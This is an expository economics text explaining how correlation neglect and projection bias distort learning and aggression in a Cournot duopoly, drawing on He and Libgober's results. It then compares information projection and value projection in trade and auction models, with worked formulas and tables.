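Each firm also knows its rival's aggression, the $\alpha$ in $q = \alpha s$, but does not see the rival's signal or output on any given day.

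### Right about demand, wrong about the rival

He and Libgober's Lemma 1 covers what a firm can work out from its own signal. Its best estimate of demand is $\gamma s_i$, and its best estimate of the rival's signal is $\psi(\kappa)s_i$. The error structure above implies that

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma_\omega^2}{\sigma_\omega^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \psi(\kappa) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,c(\kappa)$$

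As before, only the forecast of the rival's signal depends on the correlation. A firm with a high signal should attribute part of it to strong demand, which also raises the rival's signal, and part to error, which raises the rival's signal only to the extent that the error is shared. So $\psi$ rises with $\kappa$, from $\gamma$ when the errors are independent to 1 when the two signals are always identical.

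### From a low price to a wrong estimate

In the earlier example, the variances are 1 and the true correlation between the firms' errors is 0.5, so $\gamma$ is 0.5, $\kappa^*$ is 0.5 and $\psi(\kappa^*)$ is 0.75. Let the true price sensitivity $r^*$ be 1. Both firms set output at 0.2 times their signal, which is close to what two well-informed firms would choose. Firm 1 neglects the correlation completely, so it believes that $\kappa$ is 0 and therefore that $\psi$ is 0.5.

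One day firm 1 sees a signal of 2. It correctly estimates demand at 1 and produces 0.4. It expects the rival to have seen a signal of 1 and to be producing 0.2, so it expects the two firms' average output to be 0.3. If it thought $r$ was 1, it would expect a price of 0.70. But when firm 1's signal is 2, the rival's signal is 1.5 on average and its output is 0.3, so average output is 0.35 and the price averages 0.65.

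One such day proves nothing, because demand and noise also move the price. But the shortfall persists on average when the signal is 2, so the firm has to explain it. Since the firm is sure about $\kappa$ and right about demand, it concludes that output lowers the price more than it had thought. The price averages 0.35 below estimated demand, and the firm believes that an average output of 0.3 caused this, so it sets $r$ at 0.35/0.3, or about 1.17.

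Bad days lead the firm to the same conclusion. After a signal of −2, it cuts its output by 0.4 and expects the rival to cut by 0.2, but the rival cuts by 0.3 on average. The price falls less than the firm expected, so output again seems to matter more than it had thought. The surprises on good and bad days cancel, so the average price is what the firm expects whatever it believes about $r$. The firm learns about $r$ only from how the price varies with its own signal.

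The general formula takes two steps. After a signal $s_i$, a firm that believes in $\kappa$ and $r$ expects an average price of

$$\gamma s_i - \tfrac{r}{2}\big(\alpha_i + \alpha_j\psi(\kappa)\big)s_i$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the rival's aggression. The price it actually sees averages the same expression with $r^*$ and $\kappa^*$ in place of $r$ and $\kappa$. The two agree for every signal only if the second terms are equal, which gives the estimate in He and Libgober's Lemma 3:

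$$\hat r = r^*\,\frac{\alpha_i+\alpha_j\psi(\kappa^*)}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j\psi(\kappa)}$$

A firm that neglects correlation has too small a $\psi$, so the denominator is too small and $\hat r$ is too high. A firm with projection bias, which overstates the correlation, gets an estimate that is too low. In the example:

| Perceived $\kappa$ | Rival's expected signal when own signal is 2 | Price expected if $r$ were 1 | Estimated $r$ |
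|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 (true) | 1.5 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

A firm chooses its output partly by how much it expects extra output to lower the price. A wrong belief about correlation leads it to misjudge this price sensitivity, which distorts its behaviour. He and Libgober call this effect the learning channel.

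### How large the error can be

The misjudgment is usually not very large. In the numerical example that He and Libgober use for their charts, $\kappa^*$ is 0.3 and the variances are again 1. If the two firms are equally aggressive, even ignoring the correlation completely raises the estimate by only about 5%, because the true correlation between the errors is just 0.16.

The quality of the firms' information matters more. Neglecting the correlation leaves $\psi$ too low by $(1-\gamma)$ times the neglected correlation, so the mistake shrinks as signals become more accurate and $\gamma$ rises. Two firms that both know demand almost exactly will have nearly the same signal whether or not their small errors are correlated. In the example with $\kappa^*$ at 0.5, the overestimate is 41% when $\gamma$ is 0.1, 17% when it is 0.5, and about 3% when it is 0.9.

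The error also depends on how strongly the rival responds to its signal. If the rival ignores its signal, $\alpha_j$ is 0 and the firm estimates $r$ correctly, because there is no unseen reaction to misjudge. If the rival responds twice as strongly as the firm does, the overestimate in the example grows to 25%.

### Best-fitting beliefs

A firm that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule settles on the value of $r$ that matches average prices. Each day's price shifts the firm's odds between two candidate values of $r$, according to how likely that price was under each. Over many days, the firm comes to favor the candidate that makes the observed prices likeliest on average, even if every candidate is wrong.

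The usual measure of how badly a candidate does is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution of outcomes $f^*$ and a candidate distribution $f$, it is

$$D(f^*\,\|\,f) = \int f^*(y)\,\ln\frac{f^*(y)}{f(y)}\,dy$$

This divergence is the average amount by which the log odds move each day in favour of the truth and against the candidate. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A best-fitting candidate is one with the smallest divergence among those the person considers possible. Berk (1966) showed that the beliefs of a Bayesian with a misspecified model concentrate on the best-fitting candidates in the long run, a result He and Libgober (2025) recall in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*.

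When a firm neglects correlation, a false value of the price sensitivity $r$ fits its data better than the true one. Suppose the price noise has a variance of 0.5 and the firm initially considers the true value, 1, and a false value, 1.17, equally likely. Given its belief about $\kappa$, the divergence is about 0.00065 a day for 1 and zero for 1.17. After ten years of daily prices, the firm will typically put the odds at about eleven to one in favour of 1.17. More data makes it more confident in the wrong value, but slowly, because the evidence from any single day is small compared with the ordinary movement of prices.

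Which belief fits best also depends on what every firm does, because the firms' outputs help determine the prices they learn from. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) builds a solution concept around this feedback. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one given their belief, and each player's belief is the one, among those they consider possible, that best fits the outcomes everyone's strategies produce. Ordinary Nash equilibrium is a special case in which the players' models contain the truth.

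In He and Libgober's own concept, a firm estimates a single $r$ from its encounters with all types of rivals, whereas a Berk-Nash equilibrium between two types would use only data from encounters between those two. This makes no difference when a firm meets only one type of rival, as in the example.

### Why the wrong estimate fits exactly

A firm that neglects correlation won't see a poor fit that could make it doubt its beliefs, because He and Libgober's Lemma 3 also shows that the divergence at the best estimate is exactly zero. Other wrong beliefs can fit badly even at their best estimate. For example, if someone fits the best straight line to a curved relationship, the points will still bend away from it, and a careful person would notice this and start to doubt that the relationship is straight.

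The firm can misjudge how prices respond to output because it observes only its signal, its output and the price. The model holds the variance of the signals constant, so their distribution doesn't depend on $\kappa$, and output is a fixed multiple of the signal. The firm can therefore learn only from how the price is distributed given its signal. That distribution is normal, with an average proportional to the signal and a spread that is the same for all signals, so two numbers describe it for every signal. The firm has two unknowns to adjust, and it chooses $r$ to match the average and the noise variance to match the spread.

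In the example, prices on days with the same signal have a variance of 0.96. Of this, 0.46 comes from demand and the rival's output, and 0.5 is noise. The firm that neglects correlation attributes only 0.40 to demand and the rival's output, so it estimates the noise at about 0.56. Its model of the market contains three errors, which offset one another exactly.

This exact fit is possible only if the price noise is large enough. A firm that believes both signals are always identical attributes 0.5 of the variance to demand, so it must estimate the noise at 0.46. If the true noise were less than about 0.04, the firm would need a negative variance to fit the data. He and Libgober's results assume enough noise to avoid this.

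All five rows of the table therefore fit the same records equally well. Even a firm that began with an open mind about $\kappa$ could not learn its value from these records. It could only narrow its beliefs to the pairs of $\kappa$ and $r$ that satisfy the formula, and which of those pairs it favored would depend on its initial opinion. This partly answers the complaint that it is strange for a firm to be stubborn about one parameter and flexible about another. He and Libgober take no position on how the stubborn belief arises, but once a firm has it, its ordinary experience gives it no reason to reconsider.

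### What would expose the mistake

Everything so far depends on output being a fixed function of the signal. The firm produces more only when its signal is higher, and the rival is then usually producing more as well. The firm therefore never sees how the price responds when its own output changes but its signal doesn't. The tests below follow from the formula, but He and Libgober do not state them.

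The most direct test is to change output at random. If the firm produces one extra unit on days chosen by a coin toss, the rival's output will be no different on those days, and the price will fall by $r^*/2$ on average. In the example, the price falls by 0.50, while the firm that neglects correlation expects 0.58. The firm can therefore measure the price sensitivity without any belief about the rival.

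But the test takes a long time. Suppose the firm adds random amounts to its output with a standard deviation of 0.1, about a third of the normal variation. With a noise variance of 0.5, it would need roughly 55,000 days of prices to tell 0.50 from 0.58 with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), and the experiment would cost it about a tenth of its profit. Random changes as large as the normal variation would shorten the test to about nineteen years but use up almost all the profit. A firm that sees nothing wrong with its records has no reason to run such an experiment.

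Machine breakdowns, late shipments and strikes change a real firm's output for reasons unrelated to its demand signal. He and Libgober's model leaves out such events, so an exact fit is less likely in a real market than in the model. Yet they would not be enough to correct a firm that never doubts its belief about $\kappa$. If they varied its output as much as its signals do, its best-fitting estimate of $r$ would fall only from 1.17 to about 1.12, a compromise between two patterns that it cannot reconcile. The firm could learn from the remaining misfit only if it looked for it.

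Seeing the rival's output is far more useful than seeing the price. In the example, the rival's output rises by 0.15 on average for each unit of the firm's own signal, while the neglecting firm expects 0.10. Other factors move the rival's output much less than they move the price, so about a month of daily figures would be enough to detect the difference. The figures would also rule out the explanation that the rival responds more aggressively to its signal than expected, because a rival with an $\alpha$ of 0.3 instead of 0.2 would have output that varies 50% more.

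This makes one of the model's assumptions look awkward. Each firm is supposed to know how aggressive its rival is, and the obvious way to find out is to watch the rival's output. A firm that does this day by day will also discover the correlation. The assumption is easier to accept if the firm sees its rival's output without dates, perhaps in annual figures that show how widely production varied. That spread depends on $\alpha_j$ but not on $\kappa$, so a firm with only that information would judge the rival's aggression correctly but learn nothing about the correlation. The mistake is therefore most plausible in markets where firms know their competitors' habits but not their daily decisions.

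A change in either firm's behaviour would also expose the error, which stays hidden while similar firms compete in a stable way. The estimate of $r$ depends on how aggressive both firms are. If a firm doubled its own $\alpha$ to 0.4 and estimated $r$ again, it would get 1.10 instead of 1.17, although the market had not changed. If its rival doubled $\alpha$ instead, the firm would get 1.25. He and Libgober note that if a firm regularly meets two types of rival, one more aggressive than the other, no single set of parameters can fit all of its data exactly.

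### Other ways to mislearn demand

In other models of mislearning, too, a person holds on to one wrong belief and adjusts another to fit the results. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies someone who overestimates their own ability. When results disappoint, this person blames outside conditions, acts on that pessimistic view and gets worse results, which make the conditions look worse still.

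A mild version of this loop can occur in the duopoly. If the neglecting firm responds to its high estimate of $r$ by becoming less aggressive, the rival's reactions make up a larger part of the output the firm is trying to explain, and its estimate rises further. If the neglecting firm's $\alpha$ fell from 0.2 to 0.18 and the rival's stayed the same, the estimate would rise from 1.17 to 1.18.

In *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players*, Murooka and Yamamoto extend the analysis of this kind of mistake to people who interact. In one of their cases, a firm that misjudges one aspect of demand ends up too pessimistic about another, such as how steeply the price falls with output. Their benchmark, which covers Cournot duopoly, concerns firms that are wrong about the market and know of each other's wrong beliefs. In *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence*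 (2023), Ba and Gindin find that two overconfident people who affect each other's learning can make each other's beliefs more or less distorted.

In all these models, the original mistake is about ability or the market. He and Libgober's firm starts with an accurate view of both but is wrong about what somebody else knows. It comes to a false belief about the market only because it relies on that mistake when interpreting prices.

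*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* contains a simpler duopoly in which the error runs the other way. There are no private signals, and the price is $\beta - r(q_1+q_2)$ plus noise. The firm has a fixed, wrong belief about $r$ and learns the intercept $\beta$, the price at which buyers would purchase nothing. If $\beta$ is 10, $r$ is 1 and the two firms produce 6 units between them, the price averages 4. A firm that believes $r$ is 0.5 thinks that 6 units lower the price by only 3, and concludes that $\beta$ is 7. It underestimates demand because it underestimates how much output lowers the price, and its beliefs correctly predict the average price as long as total output stays at 6.

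## Does correlation neglect make competing firms more or less aggressive?

Correlation neglect makes competing firms slightly less aggressive if they have to learn the price sensitivity $r$ from market prices, and more aggressive if they already know it. Projection bias has the opposite effect in each case. This is because a wrong belief about the rival's signal changes a firm's output in two opposing ways.

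### The best response

Suppose firm $i$ sets its output at $\alpha_i$ times its signal and its rival, firm $j$, uses $\alpha_j$. If firm $i$ believes in a correlation parameter $\kappa$ and a price sensitivity $r$, its expected profit in He and Libgober's model is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i^2]\left(\gamma\alpha_i - \tfrac{r}{2}\alpha_i^2 - \tfrac{r}{2}\psi(\kappa)\alpha_i\alpha_j - \tfrac12\alpha_i^2\right)$$

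As before, the firm estimates demand as a fraction $\gamma$ of its signal and forecasts the rival's signal as a fraction $\psi(\kappa)$ of its own. The term $\gamma\alpha_i$ is the gain from producing more when demand is strong. The next two terms are the losses from the lower price caused by the firm's own output and by the rival's, and the last is the cost of production. The factor in front only scales the total.

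The best $\alpha_i$ is the one at which a small change no longer raises profit, which gives the formula in He and Libgober's Lemma 2:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\gamma - \tfrac{r}{2}\psi(\kappa)\,\alpha_j}{1+r}$$

No strategy, whether or not it is a multiple of the signal, does better against such a rival. For any given signal, profit is quadratic in output, and the firm's forecasts of demand and of the rival's output are both proportional to the signal, so the best output is too.

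The minus sign in front of $\alpha_j$ means that a firm should respond less to its own signal when its rival responds more, because the rival's extra output tends to arrive on the same days and lower the price.

### Two opposing effects

A firm that neglects correlation has too low a $\psi$, so when its signal is good, it expects too little output from its rival and raises its own output more than it otherwise would. The direct effect of the error is to make the firm more aggressive.

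But a firm that has to learn $r$ from prices also overestimates it, as the previous section explained. A higher $r$ lowers the best response through both the numerator and the denominator, so this indirect effect makes the firm less aggressive.

For their charts, He and Libgober set both variances to 1, the true price sensitivity $r^*$ to 1 and the true $\kappa^*$ to 0.3, so $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the correct $\psi$ is 0.578. If the rival's aggression stays at 0.2, a correctly informed firm chooses an aggression of 0.221. A firm that believes the errors are independent uses a $\psi$ of 0.5 and chooses 0.225 if it knows that $r$ is 1. If it has to learn $r$ from prices, it comes to believe that $r$ is about 1.05 and chooses about 0.218.

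He and Libgober describe the overall effect as ambiguous before one solves the model, since either effect could be larger. In the solution, the indirect effect is always larger.

### Two firms with the same error

The simplest case has two firms that hold the same belief about $\kappa$. They choose the same aggression, so $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ in the best response are equal, and solving for them gives

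$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{1+r+\tfrac{r}{2}\psi(\kappa)}$$

If the firms know $r$, correlation neglect affects their behavior only by lowering $\psi$. This makes the denominator smaller, so firms that neglect correlation are more aggressive.

If they learn $r$, the estimate derived in the previous section applies. With equally aggressive firms it simplifies to

$$\hat r = r^*\,\frac{1+\psi(\kappa^*)}{1+\psi(\kappa)}$$

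Putting this estimate into the formula for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{1+r^*\,(1+\psi(\kappa^*))\cdot\dfrac{1+\psi(\kappa)/2}{1+\psi(\kappa)}}$$

The firms' belief about correlation now enters only through the last fraction, which can be rewritten as

$$\frac{1+\psi/2}{1+\psi} = \frac12+\frac{1}{2(1+\psi)}$$

The denominator falls as $\psi$ rises, so firms are more aggressive the more correlation they perceive. This is true for every value of the true price sensitivity, the true correlation and the quality of the signals. Firms that neglect correlation and learn $r$ therefore always respond less to their signals than correct firms, and firms with projection bias always respond more.

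With He and Libgober's chart parameters, the formulas give these values:

| Perceived $\kappa$ | $\psi$ | Estimated $r$ | Aggression if firms learn $r$ | Aggression if firms know $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete neglect) | 0.500 | 1.052 | 0.2160 (−1.1%) | 0.2222 (+1.7%) |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.578 | 1.000 | 0.2185 | 0.2185 |
| 0.6 (projection) | 0.846 | 0.855 | 0.2256 (+3.3%) | 0.2063 (−5.5%) |
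| 1 (extreme projection) | 1.000 | 0.789 | 0.2290 (+4.8%) | 0.2000 (−8.4%) |

Under complete neglect, the direct effect raises aggression from 0.2185 to 0.2222, and the indirect effect then lowers it to 0.2160. With a perceived $\kappa$ of 0.6, the direct effect lowers aggression to 0.2063, and the indirect effect then raises it to 0.2256.

These differences are small, and they are calculated from a model, not measured in real firms. After a signal of 2, two firms that account for the correlation would each produce 0.437 units, and two that neglect it would each produce 0.432. The average price would be 0.655 in the first case and 0.659 in the second, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real price data.

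Neglect has a small effect in the example because the correlation is low. If $\kappa^*$ were 0.5, complete neglect would lower aggression by 3.4% for firms that learn $r$ and raise it by 5.6% for firms that know it. The effect is largest when the signals are poor and the rival sees the same signal. With a $\gamma$ of 0.1 and a $\kappa^*$ of 1, aggression would fall by 14% for firms that learn $r$ and rise by 22% for firms that know it.

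The two firms together would earn most if each set its aggression at

$$\alpha^{TEAM} = \frac{\gamma}{1+r^*+r^*\psi(\kappa^*)}$$

which is 0.1940 in the example. This is lower than any value in the table because each firm, when it chooses for itself, ignores the damage its output does to the other's price. He and Libgober show that two firms with the same belief about $\kappa$ who learn $r$ are always more aggressive than this. Neglect moves them toward the joint optimum, but in the example even complete neglect closes only a tenth of the gap.

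### Why the indirect effect is larger

The algebra shows that learning more than undoes the direct effect, but not why. The reason is easier to see by looking at what a firm needs to know when it chooses its output. Producing one more unit brings in the market price, costs $q_i$ to make, and lowers the price of the $q_i$ units the firm is already selling by $r/2$ each. The best output is where these balance:

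$$q_i = \mathbb{E}[P\mid s_i] - \tfrac{r}{2}\,q_i$$

So the firm needs to forecast the price and estimate how much its own output moves that price. Its beliefs about the rival matter only because they affect the forecast.

A firm that learns $r$ from prices ends up with a correct forecast, because its estimate of $r$ fits the average price after each signal. Its mistake about the rival therefore no longer affects the forecast, and the direct effect is gone. But the firm gets this forecast by adopting the wrong $r$, which it also uses to judge how much its own output affects the price. With complete neglect in the example, it thinks an extra unit of its output lowers the price by 0.526, when the true figure is 0.5, so it produces less than it would if it knew the true figure.

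A firm that knows $r$, by contrast, judges its own influence correctly, but its forecast stays wrong. When two such firms compete and both neglect correlation, a firm with a signal of 2 expects a price of 0.667 but gets 0.649 on average, so it produces too much.

This difference also affects how easily each firm could discover its mistake. The records of the firm that learns $r$ fit its beliefs exactly, but those of the firm that knows $r$ don't. If that firm were willing to reconsider $\kappa$, it could learn the true value from the same prices, though this could take a very long time. If the price noise has a variance of 0.5, a neglecting firm would need about 25,000 days of prices to detect the gap with reasonable confidence (two standard errors). A firm with a perceived $\kappa$ of 0.6 makes a larger mistake and would need about 2,400 days, or between six and seven years.

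### When only one firm is mistaken

A biased firm will often face a rival with correct beliefs. The indirect effect is still larger in this case. For any given aggression of the rival, the biased firm's choice satisfies

$$\gamma = \alpha_i + r^*\big(\alpha_i+\alpha_j\psi(\kappa^*)\big)\left[\frac12+\frac{\alpha_i}{2\big(\alpha_i+\alpha_j\psi(\kappa)\big)}\right]$$

The bracket falls as the perceived correlation rises, and the right-hand side rises with $\alpha_i$, so a firm that perceives more correlation must choose a higher $\alpha_i$ to make the two sides equal.

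The correct rival then adjusts in the opposite direction. In the example:

| The biased firm | Its aggression | The correct rival's aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Complete neglect, learns $r$ | 0.2156 | 0.2189 |
| Complete neglect, knows $r$ | 0.2228 | 0.2178 |
| Perceived $\kappa$ of 0.6, learns $r$ | 0.2267 | 0.2173 |
| Perceived $\kappa$ of 0.6, knows $r$ | 0.2033 | 0.2206 |

Each change has the same sign as when both firms are biased. The changes in the biased firm's behaviour are also slightly larger, because the rival does less when the biased firm becomes more aggressive and more when it becomes less aggressive. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. The rival can adjust in this way only because each firm knows how strongly the other responds to signals.

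Whether correlation neglect makes a firm more or less aggressive depends on whether the firm learns $r$, not on its opponent. The opponent does affect whether the biased firm gains from the change, and a later section covers those profits.

### What counts as knowing the price sensitivity

He and Libgober treat learning $r$ and knowing it as separate cases. The firm that knows $r$ has a single fixed belief about the market, which is right about $r$ and wrong about $\kappa$. In their later, more general paper, they call this a singleton model. A firm with such a model can still learn what others do, but no data will change its view of how the market works.

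A real firm could come close to this if it had once measured $r$ by varying its output at random, or had bought a good estimate from a consultant. But if the consultant had estimated $r$ from the firm's own records and accepted the firm's view of the rival, the estimate would contain the same mistake, and the firm would be in the learning case without realising it.

When market conditions change, a learned error is also a more reliable source of restraint or aggression than a fixed one. In the example, two equally aggressive firms that completely neglect correlation overestimate $r$ by 5.2%, whatever its true value. If $r^*$ rises from 1 to 3, they raise their estimate from 1.05 to 3.16 and remain a little less aggressive than correct firms. By contrast, two firms that are right about $\kappa$ but always believe that $r$ is 1.5 are too cautious when $r^*$ is 1 and too aggressive when it is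 3.

### Which assumptions carry the result?

He and Libgober's result depends heavily on a demand curve in which a single number, $r$, describes how the firm's own output and its rival's each affect the price. This makes sense if the two firms sell identical goods, such as wheat or crude oil, but less sense if they sell different brands of car.

Suppose instead that each firm's price falls by $a$ for each unit it produces and by $d$ for each unit its rival produces. A neglecting firm that knows $a$ and learns only $d$ will underestimate the rival's reaction and overestimate $d$ to exactly the same extent. Its price forecast and its view of its own influence are then both right, so it chooses the same output as a correct firm. If it knows $d$ and has to learn $a$, it overestimates $a$ and produces too cautiously, as in the original model. He and Libgober don't analyse these variants, but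 the results follow from the same steps. The restraint comes from the firm misjudging the effect of its own output, so it disappears if the firm learns that effect separately.

The result also assumes that firms choose quantities. Lambert, Martini and Ostrovsky note that games with quadratic payoffs and linear best responses, which they study, also describe Bertrand competition, in which firms choose prices. The mathematics is similar, but the signs can change. Suppose each firm has no production costs, sells $\omega - b\,p_i + d\,p_j$, and raises its price in proportion to its signal.

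A neglecting firm that knows $b$ and $d$ expects its rival to raise its price less on a good day than the rival really does, so it raises its own price less. If the firm has to learn $b$, it finds that it sells more on good days than expected. It therefore underestimates how much its customers care about its price, and raises its price more than a correct firm would. Learning again reverses the direct effect, but this time it makes the neglecting firm respond more strongly to its signal. In markets of this kind, the firm charges more than a correct one on good days and less on bad days, so correlation neglect doesn't simply soften competition.

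Linear demand and normally distributed signals matter mainly because they let one wrong estimate of $r$ fit the firm's records exactly. If the price fell faster at high output than at low output, the firm might need a different $r$ for good days than for bad ones, and it could notice this. Small departures from linearity would make the fit inexact, but they might not change the direction of the effect.

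A higher or lower cost of production changes the 1 in the denominator of the formula for $\alpha$ but not the direction of each effect. The number of firms doesn't change the direction either, but it does change the size. Suppose ten firms with He and Libgober's parameters compete, with the same correlation between each pair and a price that still depends on average output. Complete neglect lowers their aggression by 0.7% if they learn $r$ and raises it by 4.2% if they know it, compared with 1.1% and 1.7% for two firms.

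In a large market, each firm has almost no influence on the price, so misjudging that influence hardly matters. The firm only needs to forecast the price, and learning corrects that forecast. But a firm that doesn't learn has to forecast the combined output of many rivals, and a wrong belief about correlation distorts that forecast. The result that neglect makes firms hold back therefore applies mainly to markets with few competitors.

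Finally, the direct and indirect effects would both disappear if the firm corrected its wrong belief about $\kappa$.

He and Libgober extend the analysis to a wider class of two-player games in which each player has a private signal and the equilibrium is unique and linear. They do not claim that neglect makes players less aggressive in all such games. Their general condition depends on how the opponent's equilibrium behaviour changes when a player's belief about $\kappa$ moves slightly away from the truth, and on whether that change helps or harms the player. Both depend on the game's payoffs and learning problem. In the duopoly, one case they work out completely, the sign depends on the learning channel. If the opponent's action has no effect on the player's payoff, as for a firm with no competitors, the condition never favours a small error.

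## Is projection bias simply the opposite of correlation neglect?

Projection bias is the opposite of correlation neglect in the duopoly, where the two are opposite mistakes about $\kappa$ and change a firm's aggression in opposite directions. Elsewhere, projection can mean believing that others know what one knows or like what one likes, and neither belief is the same as overstating the correlation between two noisy signals.

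Whether projection has an opposite therefore depends on the kind of projection and on whether the market contains a real correlation to neglect. Researchers have published the market effects of each kind, but outside the duopoly they have mostly not worked out how someone who neglects correlation would behave in the same markets. Those answers have to come from reasoning with the same models.

### Believing that others know what you know

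*Projection Equilibrium* (Madarász, 2013) models information projection in games, where a player believes that with some probability $\lambda$ the opponent can act on the player's private information. The counterpart mistake is ignorance projection, the belief that others don't know what one doesn't know oneself. A player who makes both mistakes thinks that, with probability $\lambda$, the opponent has exactly the player's own information.

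Madarász uses this combination to explain the winner's curse, in which buyers overpay because they tend to win when the object is worth little. Suppose a seller knows an object's quality $q$, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The object is worth $q$ to the seller and $1.5q$ to the buyer, who doesn't know $q$ and makes a single offer $p$. The seller accepts only if $q$ is no higher than $p$, so the objects sold have an average quality of $p/2$ and are worth $0.75p$ to the buyer on average. The buyer loses a quarter of the price on average and does best to offer nothing. Yet in an experiment by Ball, Bazerman and Carroll, subjects offered 55 on average, even with several rounds to learn.

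A buyer who projects ignorance thinks that the seller may not know the quality either. Such a seller would value the object at 50, the average, and accept any offer from 50 upward, and the buyer would get an object worth 75 on average. The buyer therefore expects an offer of 50 to earn

$$(1-\lambda)(-6.25) + \lambda\,(25)$$

which is positive if $\lambda$ is above 0.2. A higher offer would only waste money, so the buyer offers 50, close to what people did.

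In Holt and Sherman's experiments, buyers offered too much in one version and too little in another. Projection can explain both results, because a projecting buyer offers the average quality whether the best offer is lower or higher. Madarász calculates that, for this explanation to work, buyers only need to believe there is a 1.6% chance that the seller doesn't know the quality in the first version, and a 7% chance in the second. This kind of projection can therefore make people bid either too much or too little.

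Sellers seem to project as well. In a version by Samuelson and Bazerman, the object was worth 30 more to the buyer than to the seller, and half of the sellers asked for exactly the buyer's value, as if the buyer could see the quality. This fits information projection, which has a lot of direct support. Explaining the buyers' behaviour requires ignorance projection, which Madarász acknowledges has much less direct evidence.

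Correlation neglect is undefined in this trade because the seller knows the quality exactly and the buyer has no signal, so there are no two errors that could be correlated. The most closely related mistake is to overlook that the seller's decision depends on what the seller knows, which Eyster and Rabin call being "cursed". A fully cursed buyer expects whatever he gets to be worth 75 on average, and offers 37.5. Like projection, this mistake leads the buyer to offer too much.

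Information projection does have an opposite when both sides hold noisy signals. In He and Libgober's example, the rival produces 0.126 units on average for each unit of a firm's own signal, but would produce about 0.195 if it had seen both firms' signals. A firm that thinks its signal may have leaked therefore expects too much output from its rival when its own signal is high, as does a firm that overstates $\kappa$. This follows from the duopoly formulas, but He and Libgober do not analyse it.

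Madarász also applies information projection to financial advice. An adviser earns a fee for recommending an asset and loses reputation if an investor checks and finds a lie. Investors differ in how easily they can check. An investor who projects thinks the adviser may know how easily she can check, so if checking is fairly easy for her, she believes the adviser wouldn't risk lying to her. With strong enough projection, or a large enough fee, some investors trust the advice too much and none trusts it too little. The asset's seller then profits from paying for favorable recommendations if the market is big enough. Telling investors about the fee doesn't help, because in the model they already know about it, but capping the fee can.

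Nothing in this market corresponds to neglecting the correlation with an opponent's signal. But an investor could neglect correlation among her own sources, for instance by treating two advisers paid by the same seller as independent. She too would be overconfident in good recommendations, but for a different reason.

### Believing that rivals value the good as you do

Gagnon-Bartsch, Pagnozzi and Rosato (2021), in *Projection of Private Values in Auctions*, study bidders who know what an object is worth to them but overestimate how close other bidders' values are to their own. A bidder with value $t$ believes that a rival whose value is really $t_j$ values the object at $\lambda t + (1-\lambda)t_j$. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, a bidder with a value of 30 thinks rivals' values run from 6 to 86. He also thinks everyone else shares this view of the distribution.

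In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid. The best bid is what the strongest rival's value would be, on average, if it were below one's own. For a projecting bidder, this becomes

$$\hat b = (1-\lambda)\,b^* + \lambda t$$

where $b^*$ is the correct bid. Since $b^*$ is below $t$, every bidder bids too much. This is easy to understand for someone with a high value, who thinks that rivals want the object badly too. Someone with a low value underestimates rivals on average, but a bid matters only when all rivals have lower values, and he thinks that those rivals are closer to him than they are.

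The effect depends on the auction format. The example below has three bidders, values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and $\lambda = 0.2$.

| What the winner pays | Correct bid for a value of 30 | Projecting bid | Average revenue, correct bidders | Average revenue, projecting bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest bid | 20 | 22 | 50 | 55 |
| The second-highest bid | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| The third-highest bid | 60 | 54 | 50 | 45 |

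In a second-price auction, bidding one's own value is best whatever rivals do, so mistaken beliefs about them don't matter. In a third-price auction, bidders with correct beliefs bid more than their value because they expect to pay much less than their bid. Projecting bidders think rivals' bids are closer together, so they bid less far above their value. The three formats bring in the same revenue on average when bidders have correct beliefs, a standard result in auction theory, but not when bidders project.

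Experience may not correct a projecting bidder's beliefs. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues show that he predicts his chance of winning correctly, and if he learns the price only when he wins, everything he sees agrees with his beliefs. This resembles the exact fit in the duopoly. But if the auctioneer announces every winning bid, losers will find the winning bids higher than they expected.

Many objects also have a part of their value that is the same for everyone, such as the cost of repairing a flat. When another bidder drops out early, a projecting bidder who loves the neighbourhood assumes that the other loves it too and must have learned that the repairs will be expensive. A projecting bidder who dislikes the neighbourhood is less worried about the repairs after seeing the same bidder drop out. The bidder who likes the flat most therefore becomes too pessimistic, and someone who values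 it less wins more often, especially in auctions with openly rising prices.

If private values are independent, a correlation neglecter makes no mistake, because there is nothing to neglect. If values are correlated, for instance because tastes follow a fashion, he does make one. It still has no effect in a second-price auction with private values, but it does in a first-price auction. The table shows two bidders whose values are each spread evenly from 0 to 100. The correlation, where there is one, is one third. (With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the joint density is $1+(2x-1)(2y-1)$.)

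| Bidder's belief | Bid with a value of 30 | Bid with a value of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Values are independent | 15.0 | 40.0 |
| Values have a correlation of one third | 14.4 | 42.5 |
| Value projection with $\lambda$ = 0.2, in a market with independent values | 18.0 | 48.0 |

If the values are correlated, a bidder who neglects the correlation (first row) bids too much when his value is low and too little when it is high. A bidder who sees a correlation in independent values makes the opposite mistake. Value projection differs from both because it raises every bid.

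Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues use an example to show how projection differs from an imagined correlation. The difference lies in what a bidder thinks rivals believe. A bidder who believes values are correlated knows that rivals with other values see the competition differently, while a projecting bidder thinks everyone sees it as he does. The paper does not study a bidder who neglects correlation, so comparing projection with correlation neglect requires inference from its results. The nearest published auction model is by Jehiel and Mierendorff (2021), whose novice bidders don't know how signals are jointly distributed and instead learn from past auctions how others' bids relate to an object's eventual value.

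### Believing that other shoppers share your tastes

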